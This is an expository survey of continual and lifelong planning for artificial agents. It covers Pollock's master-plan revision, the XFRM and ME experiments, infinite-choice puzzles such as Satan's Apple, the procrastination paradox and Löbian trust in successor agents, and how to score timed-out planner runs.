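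A robot also has to decide how soon to start computing its next chunk. Frequent updates make it more responsive but add transitions between chunks, which can make its movements unstable. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes adjusting the interval during the task. The robot follows its current chunk for longer when the scene changes little, and requests a new one promptly when it detects a significant change.

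## How can an agent act rationally if its planning never ends?

The games and robot tasks in the previous section were short, so an agent finished planning by the time the task ended, or earlier. An agent that works for years keeps receiving goals and learning new facts, so it always has more to plan. The philosopher John Pollock studied how such an agent could still choose its actions rationally. One of his main examples is a rover exploring a largely unknown planet.

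In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that the rover should keep improving the plans it already has rather than aim for the best possible plan. A plan for a limited goal usually has no best version, a plan for the rover's whole life is too large to build, and reasoning about a complex world never ends.

### Plans that can always be extended

In classical decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest *expected value*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Pollock thinks agents should choose whole plans instead, because actions affect one another. A delivery vehicle with a low battery might do best to recharge before its next delivery. But if it plans to use a cheap charging station across town and other errands will keep it there all afternoon, it may do better to deliver first.

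Planning researchers have usually compared plans by their expected values, just as decision theorists compare actions. Pollock objects that an agent can almost always reverse such a comparison by adding something to the losing plan. In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and take the copy to either of two offices. Suppose going to office 1 is worth five points, going to office 2 four, and recharging the battery three. Going to office 1 is better than going to office 2, but worse than going to office 2 and then recharging, which is worth seven. These plans still compete because only one office needs the copy. Going to office 1 and then recharging is better still, at eight points, and adding another errand to the losing plan can reverse the comparison again. If the robot may adopt only a plan that no competitor beats, it may never adopt one.

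Pollock argues against forbidding plans that combine unrelated goals, because such plans are sometimes the right choice. Suppose a truck has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once but might damage its springs, so two trips may be better than one. The two-trip plan combines two plans with separate goals, so the ban would exclude it.

The argument holds only if there is always another worthwhile goal to add. If six errands are all that matter to a robot today, it can arrange them in a finite number of ways, and at least one arrangement is best. Pollock accepts this and writes that the usual approach might well work for a mail-delivery robot. The parcel robot could therefore look for a best plan on a quiet day, but the rover's designers cannot list all its goals in advance.

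### A plan for every situation

Pollock, like Ginsberg, objects that a universal plan for the rest of an agent's existence would be too large. Such a plan would avoid the problem because there would be nothing left to add. But an agent that considers only 300 yes-or-no features can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is roughly a trillion times the estimate Pollock cites for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

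Pollock (2003) argues in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that a correct theory of rationality cannot require an agent to do something impossible. This is his answer to the objection that a perfectly rational agent would have such a plan and that real agents fall short.

Chapman's Blockhead program showed that a small circuit can sometimes act correctly in an enormous number of situations. Pollock accepts that general rules could shrink a universal plan, but he does not believe they could shrink it enough for the real world. One of his examples shows that the number of situations can be a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Pressing a button costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always removes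 a clean block but has only a 10 percent chance of removing a greasy one. The agent can press buttons 300 times, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

The agent could end up in more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, yet people quickly find the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press for a block has an expected value of 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. If the block is still there after that, it must be greasy, so a second press is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8.

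Pollock uses the example to show that an agent needs to consider only the situations its own plan might lead to. But the example also shows that an agent can sometimes find the best plan without building a universal one. So although the figure of 10⁹⁰ rules out listing every situation, it does not prove that no best plan exists or that an agent could never find one.

Another difficulty with lifelong plans, which Pollock (2000) raises in *Locally Global Planning*, is that they have no natural end date. The agent may still be working after whatever date the designer picks, and large enough gains or losses after that date could change which plan is best.

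### Reasoning without a last step

To check a plan, an agent has to reason about whether anything will interfere with it. In first-order logic, a standard system for reasoning about objects and their properties, a program can eventually find any proof that exists, but it may search forever if there is none. The rover also needs *defeasible* reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, so it is even harder to know when the reasoning is complete.

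The rover therefore has a *non-terminating planner*, meaning that its search is never complete. Pollock concludes that when the rover has to act, it must use the best plan it has found so far and be ready to replace that plan later. Even if it had found the best possible plan, it could not know this without finishing the search.

A designer can force a planner to stop by limiting how far it searches. The planner then returns the best plan it examined, but the agent still acts without knowing whether a longer search would have found a better one.

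### Improving the master plan

Pollock calls his alternative *locally global planning*. The agent makes small plans for particular goals. Its *master plan* combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Thirty ten-step plans give a master plan with 300 instructions. If each instruction depends on a separate condition, a universal plan for the same conditions would need about 10⁹⁰ instructions.

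The agent judges every possible change by its effect on the whole master plan. If M is the master plan and MΔC is the plan that results from making change C, the agent should make the change if and only if

EV(MΔC) > EV(M),

where EV stands for expected value. The difference between the two sides is the change's *marginal expected value*. This removes the office robot's difficulty, because recharging is now a separate change that the robot can add to the master plan whichever office it chooses.

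The agent applies the rule in a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose a possible change.
3. Try to calculate its marginal expected value.
4. Make the change if this value is positive, then return to step 2.

The loop has no exit. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, describes decision-making of this kind as a process "without a precise target".

Suppose the parcel robot has a master plan of two deliveries, worth 10 points. It then thinks of a plan to fetch some samples, which would be worth 6 points on its own but would delay the deliveries, reducing their value by 2. The new master plan would be worth 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 points. The change has a marginal value of 4, so the robot adopts it. Later it finds a way to fetch the samples without delaying anything.

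| Possible change | Value before | Value after | Marginal value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the plan to fetch samples | 10 | 14 | 4 | Adopt |
| Add the better plan and keep the old one | 14 | 13 | −1 | Reject |
| Replace the old plan with the better one | 14 | 16 | 2 | Adopt |

If the robot kept both plans, it would make a second trip for samples it already had. An agent revising its plans must therefore be able to delete old ones as well as add new ones. Pollock's own example is a robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station. If it adds the new plan without deleting the old one, it will drive to both stations to fill one tank.

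The result also differs from satisficing. A satisficing robot with a threshold of 12 points would reject the original plan worth 10, even if the only alternative was to do nothing. It would accept the plan worth 14 and then stop looking. Pollock's robot accepts the first plan because it is better than doing nothing, and replaces it whenever it finds a better one.

The same calculation can justify preparing for a goal the agent does not yet have. Suppose a truck has a 5 percent chance of running out of fuel on a long trip, which would lose it 100 points. Filling the tank beforehand saves 5 points on average. If stopping to refuel loses 2 points, the truck should add the stop to the master plan even though it is not yet low on fuel.

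### How plans interfere

Calculating the value of a large master plan from scratch after every change would take far too long, so Pollock has the agent assume that a new plan adds its full value and correct this only when it finds a conflict. The parcel robot would first value its new master plan at 16 points, then lower this to 14 when it detected the delay.

The assumption is risky if the robot has to act before it finds the conflict. If fetching the samples would reduce the value of the deliveries by 7 points instead of 2, the true value of the new master plan would be 9, and the robot would have made things worse. Such conflicts may be common, because all of a robot's plans use the same battery, hands and time. Checking plans in pairs is not always enough. If three plans each need 40 percent of the battery, the battery can power any two of them but not all three.

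Pollock expected that agents could often repair a conflict with a small change, such as reordering two steps. He left open whether a program could find conflicts efficiently. He did not build a planner of this kind because he thought the theory was not yet ready.

### A robot that changes plans on the way

An earlier program, XFRM, worked in a similar way. In *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, McDermott (1992) tested it on a simulated robot that moves objects around a grid. The robot starts at once with a default plan that should work but may be slow. Meanwhile, the planner simulates the plan three times and looks for problems, such as one job making the robot put down an object that another job needs it to keep holding. It then edits the plan, for instance by reordering two steps. When it finds a version with a higher expected value, the robot drops the old plan and starts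 the new one.

A robot that changes plans in the middle of a job may repeat steps it has already done. If it has to send up three puffs of smoke and gets a new plan after the second, it may start again and send five in all. McDermott avoided this by allowing only jobs that bring about or preserve some state of the world, such as a ball being at a certain place. The robot can then continue from the current state without knowing what it has already done.

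In one test, the robot took an average of 917 seconds to deliver three balls to two places without the planner (four runs) and 633 seconds with it (seven runs). With five objects, two runs without the planner took 1,679 and 1,691 seconds, and four runs with it averaged 1,430. A third task was impossible because the robot had to take two identical pyramids to different places and could not tell them apart. It gave up after 22 seconds with the planner, but without it travelled for 179 seconds before failing.

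These tests show that an agent can benefit from a planner that keeps working while it moves, but McDermott warned against treating the savings as exact. The simulated world could not keep up when the planner was running, so the planner had more time than it would have had in reality.

The robot can also lose time by changing plans. The planner might work out that the robot should begin with a job at place A, but by then the robot may have reached place B, where another job is waiting. The new plan sends it back to A. The planner makes this mistake because it evaluates plans based on the robot's situation when planning began. If it applied Pollock's rule to the current situation, it would reject any change whose benefit was smaller than the loss from going back. But recalculating takes time, during which the robot keeps moving.

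McDermott considered making the robot sit still while it planned, but pointed out that "sit still" is not always a clear instruction, since a helicopter could either hover or land. He preferred to have the program detect when the world had changed too much and then replan, while keeping the relevant conditions stable.

### An agent without a final goal

*Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes an agent called ME (Motivated Explorer) that has no final goal. It lives in a small simulated town and tries to collect as many points as it can over time. It gains points by eating, working, learning and answering questions, and loses them when it becomes hungry, tired or bored. Before each action, ME looks three steps ahead and compares up to 60 sequences of actions. It takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

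Liu and Schubert ran ME ten times for 40 actions each, and it earned 1,260.85 points on average. When it chose actions at random, it averaged −627.65. When they changed the rewards it expected so that it pursued only the goal of eating pasta it had cooked itself, it averaged 193, but over shorter runs. In the two example runs that the paper prints in full, ME earned about 32 points per action when free to take any opportunity and about 13 when it pursued only the pasta. Being free to take any opportunity therefore helped ME, but much less than the totals suggest.

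ME never stops planning, but each search looks only three steps ahead. This keeps the search small, but it also means the search can't reach more distant rewards. Cooking the pasta took at least 14 actions, so Liu and Schubert had to reward earlier steps, such as taking cooking lessons and earning money, to lead ME toward it.

ME also keeps no master plan from one action to the next. In one printed run, it walked from the gym to the school, back to the gym and then to the school again, without doing anything in between. The paper does not explain why, but an agent that kept to a plan would have been less likely to go back and forth.

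Another test supports Pollock's doubts about planning for every situation. The task was to carry coloured balls to the right places on a grid, starting with incomplete information. Three other planners tried to prepare for every possible observation in advance. Each ran out of time or memory on at least one of the five problems, while ME solved all five. However, when one of those planners also planned as it went along, it was several times faster than ME on a related set of problems. The benefit seems to come from planning during the task, not from anything special about ME.

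### When improvement stalls

An agent that considers one small plan at a time can miss an improvement that requires two. Pollock shows this with a version of the truck example in which the loads are gold and lead. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 points and the lead 4. Each trip subtracts 1 point, and carrying both loads together subtracts another 3 for expected damage to the springs.

| Master plan | Value |
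|---|---|
| Both loads on one trip | 14 − 1 − 3 = 10 |
| Gold only | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Lead only | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Each load on its own trip | 9 + 3 = 12 |

If the agent starts with the single trip, replacing it with either smaller plan alone lowers the value of the master plan. The agent can gain the two points only by adding both smaller plans at once.

Pollock's rule allows this larger change, but the agent has to think of it. With 300 small plans there are 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million groups of three, and again about 10⁹⁰ groups of all sizes. Pollock suggests starting from a single new plan and then considering the existing plans that conflict with it. Here, the agent would see that a gold-only trip makes the joint trip unnecessary but leaves the lead behind. If it planned for the lead before rejecting the change, it would find the better arrangement. This works when the missing piece is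 obvious, but the agent could still get stuck if an improvement required many changes that each looked harmful alone.

### Objections from Weirich and Morton

The philosopher Paul Weirich argues that an agent can keep the advantages of Pollock's approach and still optimize, as long as it compares only the options it has thought of. Suppose the robot has thought of two incompatible changes, one worth 4 points and the other worth 7. Pollock's inequality permits either, although he also writes that the better of two new plans is the one that adds more value. An agent that adopted the 4-point change could switch later and gain the other three points, unless it had already acted. Under Weirich's proposal, the agent would avoid this loss by choosing the 7-point change from the start.

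Under this proposal, an agent still needs something like Pollock's loop, because it has to discover its options and may always discover more. The two ideas work well together, since the agent can keep looking for changes and choose the best it has found when it has to act. Weirich also accepts that an agent may settle for improvements when it cannot realistically compare all its options.

In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock develops his theory at greater length, again asking what an agent should do given its actual limits. Morton, in a review of the book, objects that the rules for such an agent may be more complicated than those for an ideal one. Someone choosing a paperback at an airport would apparently have to see each book as part of a plan and compare these plans within an outline for a large part of their life. That could overload the limited mind the theory is meant to help.

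Pollock's answer is to assume that plans do not conflict until the agent finds that they do. The traveller can buy a book unless something suggests a problem, such as having no money left for the taxi. Morton acknowledges that Pollock tries to keep the computation manageable at every stage, but adds that people also make mistakes when they follow intricate procedures. A method that saves computation may be harder to follow correctly. This matters less for Pollock, whose main purpose is to design artificial agents, than it would for someone advising people.

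Morton's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Pollock's agent calculates its small plans carefully but gives its overall direction much less scrutiny, so it might make excellent progress toward a bad outcome. Morton claims only that Pollock has not justified this balance, because a combination of efficient parts may not be efficient as a whole, and does not claim that another balance would be better. The gold and lead example shows how this can happen on a small scale. Pollock argues that small plans normally fit together. Experiments would be needed to find out how often they don't, and the tests of XFRM and ME did not measure this.

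### Judging the action and the search

An agent can search sensibly and still act on a poor plan. Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, XFRM's robot might be acting rationally when it goes back to place A, as long as starting early and changing plans usually saves time.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, argues for judging the action and the thinking behind it separately. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have been sensible to rely on a quick method, since checking every easy answer would take too much effort, but their reasoning in this case was bad and their answer was wrong. Similarly, a designer can defend XFRM's general policy and still count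 the trip back to A as a mistake.

### When to act

Pollock's rule specifies which changes an agent should make but not how long it should look for them before acting. He refers to the time when the agent "has to act" as if something else had already fixed it. A train's departure sets such a time, but the parcel robot often has no deadline of that kind.

The stopping rule described earlier can fill this gap if the value of the master plan falls as the robot waits. Once the robot leaves under this rule, it can keep improving the later steps on the way.

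This works only if the gains from waiting eventually become smaller than the losses. Pollock also described a bottle of wine that gets better for ever, so its owner always has a reason to wait another day before drinking it.

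## Can an agent that always gains by waiting ever act?

Pollock published his wine puzzle in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. An ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. "EverBetter Wine" never stops improving, so it is always better to drink it later, but an owner who keeps waiting never drinks it, which is the worst outcome.

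Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern *discontinuity at infinity*. Each choice in an infinite series improves on the one before, but the choice at the limit, here waiting for ever, is worth far less than the value the series approaches. An agent can usually find a good option by comparing two at a time and keeping the better one, but here that method leads it to wait for ever, which is the worst option.

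### A button that pays more at each step

Suppose an agent can press a button once, earning t points if it presses at step t and nothing if it never presses. There is no best step to press, because pressing one step later always earns one more point.

The agent cannot solve this problem by predicting its own later choices. Suppose it plans to press at step 10 and never afterwards. If it reached step 11 without pressing, it would expect no later press, so it should press then. But if it would press at step 11, it should wait at step 10. A plan never to press also fails, because the agent would do better to press immediately.

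Discounting for delay can create a best step at which to press. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, pressing at step t is worth t × 0.9ᵗ. Waiting one more step multiplies this by 0.9(t + 1)/t, which is above 1 before step 9, exactly 1 at step 9 and below 1 afterwards. Steps 9 and 10 therefore tie as the best.

| Step | Payoff t, no cost of time | Payoff t, value × 0.9 per step | Payoff 2ᵗ, value × 0.9 per step |
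|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.95 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.49 | 198 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.49 | 357 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.43 | 127,482 |

A constant risk of losing the chance to press leads to the same calculation. If the button has a 10 percent chance of breaking at each step, it still works at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ, so the expected payoff is again t × 0.9ᵗ. An agent that plans to press at step 10 has a 35 percent chance of getting 10 points and otherwise gets nothing.

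### Costs that are too small

The last column of the table shows that discounting delayed payoffs does not always create a best moment to act. If the payoff doubles at each step, multiplying its value by 0.9 at each step still leaves it growing by 80 percent per step, so the agent always gains by waiting.

Deducting a fixed amount for each step can even make the outcome worse. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that can either tap a reservoir or maintain it for another step. If the reservoir gains three units per step and maintenance uses one, each further step adds two units to what the agent could have, so under the stopping rule described earlier it never stops. After 1,000 steps, it has used 1,000 units and received nothing.

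An agent that always gains by taking another risk can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent starts with $2 and can keep flipping a coin. Heads triples its money, and tails ends the game with nothing. Each flip multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so a plan to flip ten times and then quit has an expected value of about $115, although the agent has only one chance in 1,024 of winning anything. Adding another flip always raises the expected value, but an agent that never quits is certain to lose everything eventually.

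### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a related puzzle about a series of separate choices. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the pieces of Eve's apple. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2, the second is worth 1/4, and so on. If Eve takes only the first n pieces, she gets 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, so ten pieces give her more than 0.999. If she takes all of them, she leaves the Garden, which subtracts 10, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

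Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, the first piece gives her more apple and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece.

If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues reject the argument. They compare her choice to choosing an outfit. If green trousers go better than any other trousers with every combination of other clothes, the best outfit, if there is one, must include them. A best outfit is certain to exist only if the number of outfits is finite. Eve has infinitely many combinations to choose from, and none is best because she can always improve a finite selection by adding a piece. So even though each piece is worth taking on its own, she does not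 have to take them all.

She still has to choose a number. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a very large finite one, which brings her close to the upper limit on the value she can get. Where there is no upper limit, as with someone who can choose any length of life and values every year equally, they can only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two. Meacham gives a precise satisficing rule for both cases. The agent may choose any option within a tiny fixed distance of the upper limit or, if there is no limit, any option above some large fixed value.

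### Binding

Eve's choice is harder if Satan offers the pieces one at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that what she should do then depends on whether she can *bind* herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. If she can, she may commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she cannot, and she is sure that taking this piece won't affect what she does later, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

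To make this more plausible, the paper replaces Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so the only way he can improve her position is to recommend piece 37, and the same is true of every other adviser and his piece. According to the paper, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

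Meacham objects that an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, with extra options, so the fact that Eve would be fine in that problem does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. He accepts that the disaster would not count against standard decision theory if no other rule could avoid it without binding. But he describes a rule that can, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. At each choice, the agent does what it would have committed itself to at the outset if it could have. If Eve would have committed herself to ten pieces, she takes ten and refuses the eleventh.

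An obvious objection to this rule is that Eve refuses a piece that would benefit her whatever she did next. Another is that she chooses her strategy using her initial beliefs, when using her current ones might seem more reasonable. Meacham replies that the second objection begs the question if it assumes that standard decision theory defines what is reasonable. He adds that a strategy can specify different actions depending on what the agent learns, so the agent does not ignore new information.

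The dispute is about what rationality requires, and it matters less to someone designing a robot. Both sides agree that an agent that stops after ten pieces does better than one that takes them all. A designer who foresees the problem can build in either the commitment or the rule.

Bartha and colleagues connect the puzzle to *money pumps*, in which an agent accepts a series of trades that leave it with what it had at the start, but less money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each swap in turn, and many philosophers conclude that such circular preferences are irrational. Eve's choices also form a circle, but only after infinitely many steps. Each extra piece is an improvement, yet taking none is better than taking all of them.

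Agents like Eve are therefore open to a money pump, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Bartha and colleagues examine two possible solutions, binding and *deliberative dynamics*, in which an agent repeatedly adjusts how likely it is to choose each option while it deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, so being vulnerable to one would not show that an agent is irrational.

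### Leaving the button to a successor

An agent may also fail to act when it gains nothing by waiting. In the *procrastination paradox*, the agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. The name comes from a report by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it as one of seven reports from a December 2013 workshop.

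Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe the agent's reasoning. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons as follows:

1. If my successor presses the button, my goal is achieved.
2. If my successor does not press it, it must have found a good argument that someone will press it later.
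3. Either way, someone will press the button, so I don't need to.

Every successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

The second step requires the agent to trust its successor. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that have a safe default action and depart from it only if they can prove that another action is at least as good. Here the default is to press the button. To justify leaving it alone, the agent must prove that its successor's system of axioms is *sound*, meaning that whatever the successor proves is true.

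If both agents use the same system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents this. A system that could prove its own soundness could also prove its own consistency, and any system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot find the proof it needs, and it presses the button.

Its inability to trust its successor helps the agent here, but it also prevents the agent from approving a harmless change to its own program if the new version will rely on the same kind of proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports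 a proof, the machine can't conclude that the theorem is true, although it knows the assistant uses exactly the same system. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

Weaver proposes a logic with a separate notion of *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if a perfect justification for it exists. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and it avoids contradiction because it lacks the general principle that whatever is assertible is true.

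### How long can a chain of trust be?

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to one that uses T₆, but the chain ends at T₀ after seven handovers. Fallenstein and Soares consider this unsatisfactory because the agent can justify only seven changes to its program this way.

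A chain that never ends would avoid this limit. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of systems in which each proves that the next is sound. But Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are consistent but not sound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements.

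*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) includes a theorem that rules out a large class of such chains. A *Σ₂ sentence* has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, R(x, y)", where a program can check R for any particular x and y. A system is Σ₂-sound if every Σ₂ sentence it proves is true. The theorem is that no program can list an infinite sequence of Σ₂-sound systems, each containing a certain amount of arithmetic, in which each system proves that the next is Σ₂-sound.

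The button example shows why. Suppose such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … existed, and agent n used Tₙ. Each idealized agent can search through all possible proofs, and it presses the button only if its system has no proof that a later agent will press it. "A later agent presses the button" is then a Σ₂ sentence, because it means that there is a later agent x such that no y is a proof in x's system that an agent after x will press the button.

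Agent n can now reason within Tₙ. If agent n + 1 presses the button, a later agent has pressed it. If agent n + 1 does not, Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after it will, and this is true because Tₙ₊₁ is Σ₂-sound. So Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent n does not press it. This applies to every n, so nobody presses it. Every system in the sequence has then proved a false Σ₂ sentence, which contradicts the assumption that they are all Σ₂-sound.

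Infinite chains are possible if each agent trusts the next one less completely. Fallenstein built a sequence of sound systems in which each proves only that the next is consistent. System Tₙ has the usual axioms of arithmetic, plus an axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A program can check whether any particular n encodes such a proof, so if ZFC is consistent, each system can prove that the next one is consistent.

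This is enough for an agent to trust its successor's proofs of statements of the form "for every x, R(x)". "For every t, the world is not destroyed before time t" has this form if a program can simulate the world. "Someone presses the button eventually" does not, but "someone presses the button by step 100" is covered, because a program can check it by running 100 steps. An agent can therefore rely on its successors to prevent something forever, or to do something by a deadline, without running into the paradox.

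Such chains are artificial, however. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025), an infinite chain of this kind is hard, and may be impossible, to build using only natural systems.

Discounting the future also makes trust easier. Suppose an agent can earn at most one point per step, and a point t steps from now is worth 0.9ᵗ. Everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 points in total. The agent can therefore compare two plans to any precision by checking a finite number of steps, which lets it put "this plan is at least as good as that one" into the form that Fallenstein's chain covers. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an unlimited series of changes to its program, but they still consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

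### Reflective oracles and the missing base case

The paradox does not depend on formal proof, since it also arises with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold it is asked about, which keeps its answers consistent.

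Let bᵢ be the probability that the oracle assigns to agent i or a later agent pressing the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if bᵢ₊₁ equals 1. Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ would be below 1 too, since any press by a later agent also counts toward bᵢ. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ must be 1. This means no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent with one another even if nobody ever does.

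One reply is that the agents' reasoning is like a proof by induction without a base case. Each agent shows that someone will press the button if its successor's reasons are good, but those reasons depend on the next successor, and so on without end. If every chain of successors ends, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button itself. Any chain in a finite world ends, and a designer can guarantee an end by giving the first agent a counter that falls by one at each handover. The descending systems from T₇ to T₀ work this way.

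This explains the error well, and it makes the paradox much less worrying for a robot with a limited battery. A small doubt about the successor can also be enough to make an agent press the button. If each successor has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down before it can press, leaving the button to the next agent works at most 99.9 percent of the time, while pressing now is certain to work. The reply does not give an agent a way to justify an unlimited number of changes to its own program, which is what Fallenstein and Soares were looking for.

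### Which remedy works where?

The same remedy can work in one of these cases and fail in another.

| Remedy | Button that pays t at step t | Satan's Apple, one piece at a time | Button left to successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of time | Works if the cost eventually outgrows the gain | Works if each piece has a fixed cost | Works, because pressing now is better than pressing later |
| Deadline | Works, and the last step is best | Works only if it limits the number of pieces | Works, because the last agent has no successor |
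| Binding | Works, but the agent must still pick a step | Works if the commitment never fails | Works if the agent can bind a successor to press |
| Accepting a good enough moment | Works, but the standard is arbitrary | Works if Eve keeps to her standard | Does not help |

In Satan's Apple, a fixed loss per piece gives Eve a reason to stop, but a loss per minute may not. If Eve loses 0.01 for each piece she takes, she should stop after six, because the seventh is worth less than 0.008. But in Meacham's version, Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second after another 30 seconds, the third after another 15, and so on, so the waits shrink as fast as the pieces do. If Eve loses 0.1 per minute of waiting, each piece is still worth five times what she loses by waiting for it, so she never has a reason to stop. A two-minute deadline doesn't help either, because Satan has offered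 every piece by then.

An agent with a deadline may also put off acting until very late. Meacham discusses a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who believes Death is waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to go to. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. As he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. If he follows causal decision theory, a standard theory that judges actions by what they cause, he wanders back and forth for four hours and then goes to the nearer city. He would have avoided those four hours of wandering if he had bound himself to one city at the start.

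The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a tiny chance of a lapse can defeat binding when the choices never end. If Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one, she is certain to take infinitely many. An agent with only a few thousand choices left could safely ignore so small a chance.

The wine's owner can avoid waiting forever by deciding to drink it once it reaches a certain quality. This rule does not help an agent that leaves pressing the button to its successors. That agent believes it will achieve its goal in full whether or not it presses the button itself, so doing nothing already meets any standard it could set.

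## How should an attempt be scored if it ends before the goal is reached?

Goal achievement time is undefined for a run that ends before the agent reaches its goal. Anyone who compares agents has to decide what to record for such a run, and that decision can reverse the agents' ranking.

### Two planners and a 300-second limit

Suppose an engineer gives two planners the same ten problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Planner X solves all ten in 100 seconds each. Planner Y solves the five easiest in 40 seconds each and runs out of time on the other five.

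| Measure | Planner X | Planner Y | Better planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time over solved problems | 100 s | 40 s | Y |
| Average time, counting each failure as 300 s | 100 s | 170 s | X |
| Average time, counting each failure as 600 s | 100 s | 320 s | X |
| Problems solved within 60 s | 0 | 5 | Y |
| Problems solved within 300 s | 10 | 5 | X |

Leaving out the failures favours a planner that fails on hard problems. If Y also solved a sixth problem in 280 seconds, its average would rise from 40 to 80 seconds, so it would look worse even though it had solved more problems.

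Researchers can reduce this effect by reporting the number of solved problems separately and comparing times only on problems that every method solved, as *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) does. X and Y would still average 100 and 40 seconds, but these figures would now be a fair comparison on the five easy problems. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) is stricter, omitting an algorithm's goal achievement time at any setting where the algorithm failed even once and showing success rates in a separate graph. This avoids misleading averages, but it left some algorithms with almost no times to compare.

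Scoring a failed run as if it had taken the full time limit gives every run a value, but it treats a failure like a success at the last moment. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) compares the average of these times with the profit of a user who pays for each second of computing and earns a fixed amount for each solution. The two measures are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if a solution is worth nothing. With a limit of 150 seconds, for example, Y would average 95 seconds and X 100, so Y would rank first. But the user should prefer X if a solution is worth more than ten seconds of computing.

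Some competitions score a failed run as a multiple of the time limit. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that solve logic problems, used twice the limit. The multiple is arbitrary, and Graham and colleagues point out that a program's average can fall when the limit rises. With a limit of 90 seconds, X would fail every time and average 180 seconds, but raising the limit to 110 would lower its average to 100 even though it worked no faster.

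### Success against time

A graph of how many problems each planner has solved over time avoids these difficulties. Y leads between 40 and 100 seconds, and X leads afterwards. A user who knows the deadline can see which planner solves more problems by then.

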